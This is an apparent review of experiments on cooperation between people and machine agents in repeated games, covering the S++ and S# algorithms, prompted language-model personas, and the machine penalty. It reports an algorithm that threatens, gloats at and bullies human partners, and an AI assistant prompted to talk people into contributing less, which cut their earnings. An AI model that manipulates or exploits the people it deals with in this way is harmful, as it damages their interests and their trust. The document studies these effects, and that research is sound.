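S++ chooses among its experts by means of an aspiration level, α, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It first discards every expert whose potential, the highest payoff that expert could hope to earn, is below α. It picks one of the rest, follows it for m rounds and then updates the level:

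α ← λᵐ · α + (1 − λᵐ) · R,

where R is its average payoff over those rounds and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the level moves.

Suppose α starts at 4 and each update keeps 90% of the old level. At first, only the two exploitative plans in the table pass the filter. If the partner answers every attempt at exploitation with defection, the algorithm earns about 1 point a round, and α falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. Mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points a round, now passes too. If the partner accepts it, the algorithm meets its aspiration, so it keeps cooperating.

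This is called satisficing. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis and Arapostathis, 2011) describes the general principle as repeating what succeeds and dropping what fails, as in win-stay lose-shift, with a standard of success that depends on experience. A maximizer would still have reason to test whether a cooperating partner would accept a worse deal. S++ stops searching once its earnings meet its aspiration level, though it still judges success only by its own earnings. The partner's payoff helps define the plans but is not part of the aspiration level.

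If the partner gives in to the plan that pays 4 and 1.5, α stays at 4 and mutual cooperation never passes the filter.

### Adding messages

S# extends S++ by letting the players send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. It considers only experts that both fit the partner's latest proposal and meet its aspiration level. In the example above, it would act on a proposal to cooperate only once α had fallen to 3 or below. If no expert passes both tests, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. It also gives less weight to proposals from partners who fail to do what they propose.

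Second, the expert in charge generates messages about what it is doing. An expert that punishes departures from its plan starts by proposing the plan and threatening a penalty. It sends praise when its partner complies and a complaint when the partner doesn't. If the partner has profited from a departure, the expert announces the punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, and sends a message of forgiveness when it ends. Events such as a broken agreement trigger these messages, so the same ones work in different games. S# stops sending messages if its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals.

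Most learning algorithms would be hard to adapt to communicate this way, because their strategies are long lists of numbers with no obvious translation into words. S# is easier to adapt because each of its experts already represents a proposal that a person can understand.

### Twenty-five algorithms and a first test with people

Before adding speech, Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in 144 types of game with two players and two moves each. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and success in simulated evolution, separately for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second in all 18 rankings. The table shows some of the other algorithms.

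| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Mean of all 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully, which insists on the larger share | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.8 |
| S, which lacks the filter on potential | 5 / 5 / 8 | 6.4 |
| EEE, which also chooses among experts | 11 / 8 / 7 | 9.1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 15.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 9 / 17 / 24 | 17.6 |

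The classic reciprocators do well in prisoner's dilemmas, but most of these games were of other kinds, and simple fixed rules cannot adapt to a partner over thousands of rounds. Bully ranked high because the comparison rewarded payoffs, whether they came from cooperation or exploitation.

S++ was much less impressive with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, a person and S++ reached mutual cooperation in under 30% of rounds. Crandall and colleagues count a round as mutual cooperation when both players follow the plan that maximizes the product of their gains over what each could guarantee itself. People did not cooperate consistently with one another either. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment. Its 58 participants, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, did not know what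 kind of partner they had. Against human partners, S++ earned about as much as people did.

### What speech changed

For the final study, Crandall and colleagues recruited 66 people to play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game with one another and with S#. The interface hid the partner's identity, so the results do not show how people would treat S# if they knew it was a machine. Players could send messages in only some of the games. Without messages, S# was identical to S++.

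The three games call for different kinds of cooperation. A related study, *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), gives payoffs for all three. In its version of Chicken, two players who both yield get 84 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 33 and the other gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing. In the Alternator Game, the players do best by taking turns getting 100 and 40 points, for an average of 70 each.

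Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell whether S# was human, and they rated its intelligence and the clarity of its intentions about as highly as those of human partners, even though it sent more threats and hateful messages, and less praise, than people did.

Two copies of S# did better still. Without messages they cooperated about as often as two people who could talk, and with messages they did so far more reliably. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two habits:

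- **Loyalty.** After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S# seldom departed from it. Many people did, and almost all of them earned less as a result.
- **Keeping promises.** S# usually did what it had proposed, because its proposals came from the plan it was about to follow. A sizable share of people broke some of their commitments.

Neither habit required S# to value honesty or care about its partner. Loyalty came from satisficing, since the algorithm doesn't seek a higher payoff when its current one is good enough. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if people had shared both habits. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have behaved the same, but they might have become more trusting, or more tempted to cheat, if their partners had never broken a promise.

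Because the final study introduced messages from both players together, it cannot separate the effect of S#'s messages from that of the person's. Oudah and colleagues' experiments help distinguish them. In the first, 96 people each played four 50-round games with algorithms that differed in how they spoke, including one that listened to proposals but said nothing. People cooperated less with the silent version than with any that spoke, even one that insulted them. In the second, with 48 people, a polite S# that could neither state plans nor understand proposals did no better than a silent one, so the talk evidently helped by conveying plans.

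### The Block Dilemma

Speech matters most when the best arrangement for both players requires one of them to take a risk first. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) studied such a case, the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A player whose blocks all share a color or a shape, or have nothing in common, earns the blocks' total value. Any other set loses money.

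*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the S# study, gives point values for an earlier version of the game. Each player can safely earn 18 points a round. Alternatively, one player can take the squares for 40 points and leave the other the triangles for 10. If they swap every round, each averages 25, but whoever takes the triangles first gives up 8 points, hoping the partner will return the favor. Whiting and colleagues call the safe arrangement aloof cooperation and the alternating one efficient cooperation.

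Twenty pairs of people first played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. None of the ten pairs who could not communicate took turns with the squares, and most settled on the safe arrangement. Pairs who could talk often took turns, and earned $1.08 per person per round instead of $0.67. Some worked out by talking that alternating paid more. In one pair, a player kept taking the squares until the other threatened to retaliate and then did.

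Pairs of S# behaved differently. They often learned to alternate, even without messages, and almost never chose the safe arrangement. This is because S#'s aspiration level starts too high for the safe arrangement to pass the filter. Apart from a default opening move, S# at first either tries to keep the squares for itself or proposes to take turns.

Whiting and colleagues had 45 people play with a robot controlled by S#. When the robot gave no signals, people cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and both players lost money in many rounds. Cooperation was more than twice as common when the robot stated its plans, showed emotions through speech and facial expressions, or did both. Stating plans especially helped the players take turns. People averaged $0.76 a round when the robot stated its plans and $0.46 when it didn't, while the robot averaged $1.04 and $0.76, respectively.

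To check whether people cooperated less with the silent robot simply because it was a robot, Whiting and colleagues had ten more participants play, without speaking, against a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results resembled those with the silent robot, and the players fought significantly more than two ordinary players did. This suggests that the strategy was the main cause, although with only ten participants the drop in overall cooperation was borderline statistically significant. The researchers also used just one game and one algorithm across all the studies.

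People earned about half as much with the silent robot or the disguised algorithm as they did with another person. The algorithm earned about as much as a person in the same position, so the breakdown in cooperation did little to reduce its payoff, which was its objective.

### What the partner will tolerate

S# cooperates with people even though it doesn't value their payoffs. Its objective alone cannot explain this, because S++, which has the same objective but doesn't talk, cooperated half as often. Oudah and colleagues also compared S# with EEE#, which uses the same kinds of speech but a different rule for choosing experts. EEE# also learns from its own payoffs, but it retaliated immediately after only 27% of the rounds in which a person exploited it, compared with 76% for S#. People earned more when they played with EEE#, but S# earned more than EEE# did. When the algorithms spoke politely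 or neutrally, people were about as willing to play again with either.

S#'s cooperation also depends on its partner resisting exploitation. In simulated games of Chicken, S++ tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair plans only after that failed. Against the program called Bully, it learned to accept the smaller share. Against one learning algorithm, it kept the larger share, which the version without the filter on potential could not do consistently. The filter therefore made S++ so successful among algorithms partly by making it a more persistent bully. In the Block Dilemma, the robot also sought an advantage over people. In 12 of the 22 games in which it stated its plans, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares, while people made that proposal in four. Across all conditions, the robot averaged $0.90 a round and people $0.61.

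None of these experiments changed the algorithm's objective. A simple change would be to compare the aspiration level with the pair's total payoff, leaving the experts and messages as they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 points and the plan the algorithm now prefers only 5.5, so it would have no reason to begin by bullying. This change would not be enough to make the algorithm prefer taking turns in the Block Dilemma, because the squares and triangles are worth 50 points together whether the players take turns or one of them always gets the squares. The objective would also have to include equality.

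## Language models told to be cooperative, selfish or fair

To make S# favor equal outcomes, a programmer would have to rewrite the rule that measures its success, but a designer can change a language model's goal with one sentence in the prompt, the text the model reads before the game starts. That sentence can tell the model to be fair or to consider only its own points. In recent experiments, people have played with models given goals this way, exchanged messages with them before choosing a move, and taken advice from them.

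### A stated goal and a trained reward

Training adjusts the numbers in the agent's network so that moves that earned more reward become more likely. The agent never reads its objective, and after training it keeps playing the same way even if nobody calculates the reward. McKee, Bai and Fiske's prosocial agents left their partners' coins alone because taking them had lowered their reward in practice games.

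A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which developers have already trained, first to predict human text and then, usually, to give answers that people approve of. The stated goal is part of the model's input, and the model may misinterpret it. For example, an instruction to maximize both players' payoffs is ambiguous when one player can gain only at the other's expense. Earlier training may also override the prompt, so that a model trained to be agreeable stays cooperative when told to be ruthless. Even a model that describes its goal correctly may make a move that doesn't serve it.

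Trained agents can also fall short of their objectives, as the joint-payoff agents did when they left all the cleaning to one partner. Their designer can calculate the shortfall from the objective's formula, but an experimenter who gives a language model a goal in words first has to decide which moves count as following it.

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. They gave it characters such as a "ruthless equities trader" and a "selfless philanthropist" to represent four roles (altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive), and added a control. The characters played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which some partners played tit-for-tat, and a one-round game in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept.

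Across 32,400 observations, the altruistic and cooperative characters were the most generous and the selfish and competitive ones the least, with the control in between. The results convincingly supported only three of ten predictions: that the two kinder roles would cooperate more than the two harsher ones, that cooperation would be higher in the repeated game, and that the kinder roles would respond to what their partner did. They did not convincingly support the prediction that a selfish character would cooperate with tit-for-tat, which an agent maximizing its own payoff should do if the game is likely to continue. GPT-3.5 may have been imitating a type of person more than working out which moves a goal required. Its behavior also varied among the three versions Phelps and Russell tested.

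The economist John Horton told GPT-3 models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. Newer versions divided money as instructed, but the instruction made no difference to older ones. Lorè and Heydari changed the story around the game but not the players' goals. GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible in a prisoner's dilemma presented as a chat between friends, and as little as possible when the same game involved business or workplace rivals. A description of the setting can therefore affect a model's play as strongly as a stated goal.

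Designers can also train a language model on a reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this with moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the pair's total payoff. Another penalized the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Unlike the objectives discussed so far, this reward depends on moves rather than points, and the model can still retaliate without penalty. Training on moral rewards could also make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of what it learned carried over to other two-player games. These tests did not include human players.

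### Three personas and a new partner every round

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues tested how people cooperate with GPT-4 when its prompt gives it a goal. (This is not the Wang team that studied extortion.) They recruited 1,152 students in China. Some played with other students, and the rest played with GPT-4 in one of three personas. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that every round would bring a new partner. These were therefore ten one-round games, in which nobody could reward or punish a partner's earlier move. The experiment shows how a stated goal affects cooperation between strangers who can talk, but it doesn't test reciprocity between lasting partners.

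Before choosing, each player sent the other two messages. Each then received 70 points if both cooperated or 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10.

Each prompt told GPT-4 that it was a human with a certain character and goal:

- **Cooperative:** maximize its own payoff and its partner's, and care about the partner's feelings.
- **Selfish:** maximize only its own payoff, without trying to help or beat the partner.
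- **Fair:** maximize its own payoff while also valuing fairness and the partner's payoff, but put its own interests first.

The prompts were otherwise the same. They asked the model to work through the payoffs and recall its persona before choosing, but did not tell it to cooperate, defect or keep its promises.

The weight w used earlier, which multiplies the partner's payoff, shows roughly how an agent with each goal should play. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 70 + 70w and defecting 80 + 10w, so it should cooperate when w is at least 1/6. If it expects defection, the values are 10 + 80w and 40 + 40w, so it should cooperate only when w is at least 3/4. A selfish agent, with w at 0, should therefore always defect, and an agent with w at 1 should always cooperate. For weights between 1/6 and 3/4, the agent should make the same move it expects from its partner.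 The fair prompt doesn't specify a weight, but its wording suggests one in this range.

The next table covers the half of the experiment in which students knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The last column compares how often students cooperated with each kind of agent to how often they cooperated with one another.

| Partner | Games with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the partner broke | Student cooperation, in percentage points |
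|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 76% | 45% | 45% | – |
| Fair agent | 88% | 57% | 10% | −3.8 |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 68% | 0% | −16.9 |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 79% | 72% | −26.5 |

All three kinds of agent agreed to cooperate in most games, so their messages alone would not have revealed their goals. Their moves mostly fit their goals. The cooperative agents kept every agreement. The selfish agents kept 28% of theirs, though an agent that strictly maximized its own payoff would have kept none.

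The fair agents' behavior also makes sense if they gave their partner's payoff some weight. If that weight, w, is 1/2, cooperating is the better choice when the partner is at least one-third likely to cooperate. Students kept 43% of their agreements with fair agents, so an agent with this weight should usually have kept its agreements too. Annotators who read the model's written reasoning attributed its broken agreements mainly to fear of being exploited and dislike of unequal payoffs.

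The same persona could produce different behavior in different models. Wang and colleagues also gave the personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in simulations where agents played only one another. In every model, the cooperative persona cooperated most and the selfish one least. Among fair agents, however, those based on Claude broke the most agreements and those based on GPT-4 broke the fewest.

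### Why the fair agent did better

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with one another. The difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a gap of up to 13 points. Students broke more agreements with fair agents than with human partners, but they also reached more. Multiplying the share of games with an agreement by the share of agreements that students kept gives 41% for human partners, 38% for fair agents, 26% for cooperative agents and 17% for selfish agents. These figures account for nearly all the differences in the last column of the table.

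Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents even though they apparently believed these agents would keep their word. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the cooperative agents' trustworthiness at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for the fair agents and −0.6 for other students. They still broke 68% of their agreements with the cooperative agents.

The payoffs don't explain the difference either. A student earned 10 more points by defecting than by cooperating if the partner cooperated, and 30 more if the partner defected. Because the fair agents occasionally broke their agreements, a student who had agreed to cooperate gained about 12 points on average by defecting against a fair agent, and 10 against a cooperative one.

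Wang and colleagues argue that students saw the fair agents as following a human norm of cooperating but stopping when others don't reciprocate. Afterwards, students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how much other participants had cooperated, and these estimates were the best predictor of a student's own cooperation. But people who cooperate may assume that others do the same. The team also fitted a curve to data from all three personas and found that students cooperated most with agents that broke a few agreements. Those were the fair agents, so the curve largely repeats the comparison between personas. To test whether broken agreements themselves affect cooperation, an experimenter would have to vary how often an agent breaks them while keeping its persona and messages the same.

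A more basic problem is that the researchers ran different parts of the experiment in different cities. When students knew what their partners were, those playing with fair agents were in Xi'an and everyone else was in Kunming. In the other half of the experiment, students knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. There, the human pairs and the students playing with fair agents were in Xi'an, while those playing with cooperative or selfish agents were in Taiyuan. The researchers therefore never compared fair and cooperative agents within the same city.

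Some findings hold within a single city. In Kunming, students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with one another, and even less with the selfish agents. In Xi'an, when students had not been told what their partners were, they cooperated about equally with fair agents and with one another. The fair agents' advantage over the cooperative ones is less certain. It was 13 points when students knew they faced a machine, but only 4 when they had not been told, and the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

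### One conversation with GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people could respond to a partner's earlier moves. In its latest version, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. People kept the same partner throughout a game. Between games, human partners changed and the chatbot lost all memory of the previous game. Participants knew when they were playing with an AI.

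The continuation probability δ was 0.8, so the expected length of a game was five rounds. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. By the formula given earlier, the risk-dominance threshold δ* is about 0.65. With δ at 0.8, cooperation is worth the risk for a player who thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the partner is playing grim trigger rather than always defecting.

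Anwar and Georgalos used a fixed prompt but do not say what objective, if any, it gave the model. Their results therefore describe how people respond to GPT-5.2's behavior and messages, not to a known objective. The model cooperated in the first round of nearly every game and rarely defected first. In about half of its chats, it wrote that it would play tit-for-tat.

The table shows how often people cooperated.

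| Partner and communication | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. The model behaved much the same whether or not it could talk, so the chat must have worked mainly by changing people's behavior. Without the chat, many people defected against a partner that had opened by cooperating. Messages had a similar effect in Crandall and colleagues' experiment with S#. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication made people more cooperative with language models in one-round games.

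Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. This is probably because players use later conversations mostly to repair cooperation after a defection, and they had little to repair with a partner that seldom defects first.

People who could chat before every round cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with another person, a borderline statistically significant difference. It shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with human partners and unconditional cooperation with the AI.

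That may mean people felt no need to threaten a partner that kept to its stated rule. But the evidence for different strategies is limited, because the games with chat contained few defections, which are needed to tell the two strategies apart.

The conversations differed more clearly. GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in nearly all its chats. It threatened to punish defection in 96% of chats when players chatted once per game, and in 64% when they chatted before every round. People seldom threatened the AI and never threatened one another.

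Players did not always carry out their threats. In games with a chat before every round, there were 108 cases in which a player threatened a partner who had just defected, and the player then defected in half of them. At least 94 of these cases were GPT-5.2's, since people made only 14 threats in those games. GPT-5.2 seems to have let many defections go unpunished while warning its partner not to defect again, whereas GPT-4 had defected for the rest of the game after a single defection.

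In an earlier version of the study, dated March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people did not trust the AI as they trust other people. That version covered only the 126 people who had chatted with the AI, and they compared these people with human pairs from a previous experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. By the last three games, the human pairs were cooperating in 94% to 99% of moves, while cooperation with the AI stayed at about 82%. Anwar and Georgalos have since added human pairs of their own, who cooperated no more than people did with the AI.

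They no longer consider the two experiments' cooperation rates comparable, because Dvorak and Fehrler's game randomly reversed one move in ten. Such errors should make cooperation harder, though, so they can't explain why the earlier pairs cooperated so much. Differences between the participants may be the reason. Whether people appeared to cooperate less with an AI than with a person depended on which human pairs the researchers used for comparison.

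### Advice to cooperate and advice to be selfish

A language model can also affect cooperation without playing. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a five-round game in groups of up to five, some of them with an AI assistant that had no payoff of its own. In some groups the assistant was prompted to get the person to contribute more, and in others to get them to contribute less.

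In each round, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. If contributions averaged at least 6 tokens a player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If they fell short, there was an 80% chance of a simulated flood, in which all the players lost what they had kept that round. Five players who each contribute 6 tokens keep 4 each. If nobody contributes, each player has a 20% chance of keeping all 10 tokens, an average of 2. Even a selfish player should therefore contribute 6 tokens if the group would otherwise miss its target. A player gains by contributing less only if the others make up the difference.

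Players with an assistant first stated what they planned to contribute, then chatted with it for at least 30 seconds and made their final choice. Some assistants adapted their arguments to the player's social value orientation, which a questionnaire had measured. To encourage contributions, they appealed to duty with cooperative people and to protecting one's own earnings with individualistic ones. To discourage contributions, they warned cooperative people that others were taking advantage of them. Other groups had no AI assistant but saw a short written message in favor of contributing, and a control group played with neither.

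| Condition | Tokens contributed per round | Rounds out of five in which the group met its target | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Written message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative advice, general | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative advice, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish advice, general | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish advice, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

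Cooperative advice raised contributions mainly in the first round, and the effect soon faded even though people kept chatting with the assistant every round. Selfish advice changed contributions two to three times as much over the whole game, and its effect lasted to the end. Personalizing the selfish advice made it more damaging. Personalized cooperative advice had the largest effect in the first round but did no better than general cooperative advice overall.

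Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behavior may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their experiment gave selfish advice some advantages. People in the control group already contributed 6.3 tokens on average, slightly more than the target required, so they had little reason to contribute more. The selfish assistant typically suggested contributing 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one usually suggested only 1 token more. Once selfish advice had caused a group to miss its target, that failure could also affect later contributions. A fairer comparison would start from contributions well below the target and have both assistants ask for changes of the same size.

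The selfish assistant was prompted to get people to contribute less, on the grounds that this would maximize their earnings. But when it reduced contributions in this game, more groups missed their targets and the average bonus fell by 14 to 19 cents. An assistant designed to maximize a person's actual earnings would often have had to recommend contributing more.

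## How people treat a partner they know to be a machine

When an agent cooperates, its partner can return the favor or take advantage of it. People may choose differently when they know the agent is a machine, and this can produce a machine penalty, meaning that they cooperate less than they would with a person. Such a penalty may explain why people cooperated less with the imitator built by Blonski and colleagues than with one another. Other researchers have kept the partner's behavior the same and changed only what people believe about the partner.

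### Returning a favor

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 online workers in the United States. Each worker played one game once and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same four payoffs (100, 70, 30 and 0). In Chicken, both players get nothing if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, both players get 100 if they both cooperate, a player who defects always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

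| Game | Cooperated with a person / an AI | Expected a person / an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% / 78% | 56% / 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% / 34% | 79% / 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 59% / 52% |
| Chicken | 69% / 56% | 67% / 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% / 80% | 78% / 79% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, yet in three of the five rows they cooperated with it significantly less. The gap was largest for second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole gap came from people who expected their partner to cooperate. Of these, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. Judging from the counts, about 17% of those who expected defection cooperated, whether their partner was a person or an AI.

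The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. A player who defects against a cooperator in this game scores 50 points more than the partner but 50 fewer than if both had cooperated. Few people did this, so most seem to have wanted points for themselves rather than a lead over the AI.

The first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which the partner took a risk for the person's sake, with nothing to gain. The person then chose between splitting $2 equally and keeping it all. With a human partner, 43% chose the equal split, compared with 22% with an AI. Those who kept it all felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

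### Guilt and who gets the money

One explanation is that people don't feel guilty about exploiting a machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players returned an AI's cooperation and 66% returned a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a person. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

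These ratings fit the guilt explanation, but they came after the game and only from people who had exploited their partner, so they exclude anyone whom guilt had stopped from defecting. The two samples may also have differed in ways other than nationality.

People may also think exploiting a machine harms nobody. In most of the American experiments, the researchers told participants what their own points were worth but not what happened to the AI's points. In one variation, they said the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and second players in the Trust game still exploited it. But people may care less about an institution than about another person.

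Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the machine partner's earnings. Each of their 899 decision makers repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, sometimes after the partner made a kind or unkind move. The machine's moves imitated people's.

| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices | Weight on partner's payoff when ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 0.35 |
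| A machine, for another participant | 24% | 0.24 |
| A machine, for its programmer | 24% | 0.25 |
| A machine, which kept them | 13% | About 0 |
| A machine, for nobody | 9% | About 0 |
| A machine, no information given | 14% | About 0 |

People were less generous to a machine whose earnings went to nobody than to a human partner. When the machine's earnings went to another participant, this gap shrank by nearly three quarters, so most of it depended on whether a person would benefit. People were still somewhat less generous to that machine than to a human partner.

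The parameter β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In the Trust game, the second player values exploitation at 100 − 100β and cooperation at 70, so should cooperate when β is at least 0.3. The average β toward a person is 0.35, above this threshold, while the average toward a machine with no human recipient is far below it. A kind first move also made people more generous toward a person but not toward such a machine.

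Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not specify what happened to the machine's earnings. When they gave their own participants no information about this, 42% assumed that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but did not play. Many measurements of the machine penalty may therefore partly reflect a convenient belief that nobody loses when the machine earns less.

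### Fifty rounds with true and false labels

In a single game, a person can exploit a cooperative machine without consequences. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested what happens when the partner can respond. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, half of them with another person and half with S++, the silent version of S#. About half of each group received accurate information about their partner, and the rest received false information. This produced four conditions:

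| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a person. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But people cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. Disclosing the bot's identity reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which canceled its advantage. Karpus and colleagues describe this as a collapse, which overstates it, because by the end people cooperated with the disclosed bot about as much as human pairs did with each other.

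Labeling the partner a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, even when the partner had made the same earlier moves. This resembles the one-shot results, in which people were willing to start cooperating with an AI but less willing to return its cooperation. Some people may have doubted that a bot would respond to their moves, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not report what people expected their partner to do.

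The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that data suggested people did better by treating it as human. This had essentially no effect, although people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more (correlation 0.58). Some of that correlation may arise because a cooperative partner both raises a person's earnings and encourages them to cooperate.

### Groups with one machine or several

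In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) removed differences in behavior between human and machine partners by using only human players. They put nearly 2,000 people in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players decided how much to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. In some groups, the researchers told everyone that the other three players were machines.

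People falsely told that their partners were machines contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 fewer tokens a round (95% confidence interval) than people who knew that their partners were human. Some of this gap may have built up during the game, since everyone in the group held the same false belief and each person's low contributions could have discouraged the others. When the researchers said that only one or two of the other players were machines, contributions were no lower than in groups described as entirely human.

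Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) also studied mixed groups in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labeled as either a person or an AI. The bot contributed all 100 of its tokens each round, matched the group's previous average, or contributed nothing. The label changed people's contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. That test treated participants as independent, but members of each of the roughly 80 groups had influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

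People contributed more after a round in which the others had contributed more. But the bot's strategy made no significant difference to how much people contributed, even though a bot that contributed everything earned each player 37.5 tokens more per round than one that contributed nothing. The statistical model held the group's previous contributions constant, which could hide part of the bot's influence, but average contributions were also similar with all three bots. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell which member had been generous.

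Mutzner and colleagues suggest that there was no penalty because players received no individual feedback and most of the group was human. The missing-victim explanation would also predict this result, because contributing less takes money from two other people as well as from the bot.

The label doesn't always matter in two-player games either. According to Mutzner and colleagues, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) found no significant overall difference between partners labeled human and AI in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 people. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tested stated identities, but with only 30 participants.

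AI can also reduce cooperation when every player is human. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had people decide once how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a group of four. People who could not use AI themselves contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use it, and 7.39 when others in the group might be using it. This is a fall of 22%. (The paper gives 29%, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure.)

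The missing-victim explanation cannot account for this, because every partner was a person who would be paid. People felt more distant from partners who might use AI and thought those partners would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. Beliefs about what others consider appropriate may therefore also contribute to the machine penalty.

### Separating the explanations

In the Trust game, first players trusted the AI as much as they trusted a person, even though their payoff depended on its reply. Second players exploited the AI after it had cooperated. Doubt that machines reciprocate cannot explain this, because the AI had no further move. Such doubt might still matter in a repeated game, because a person who thinks a machine will ignore their moves has no selfish reason to cooperate.

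A lack of guilt is harder to separate from the lack of a victim, since people may feel no guilt because nobody loses. The most useful design so far, by von Schenk and colleagues, keeps the machine the same and changes who receives its earnings. Adding a question about guilt would help separate the two explanations. If people felt guilty about exploiting a machine only when a person lost money, the lack of a victim would explain why they otherwise felt no guilt. If they felt little guilt even when a person lost money, the machine itself must be making the decision easier.

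Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people may see no sacrifice to repay when a machine cooperates. They may assume that a human partner considered acting selfishly and decided against it, but that a machine simply carries out a fixed objective. If so, an agent given a cooperative objective might get less credit for cooperating than a person who made the same moves.

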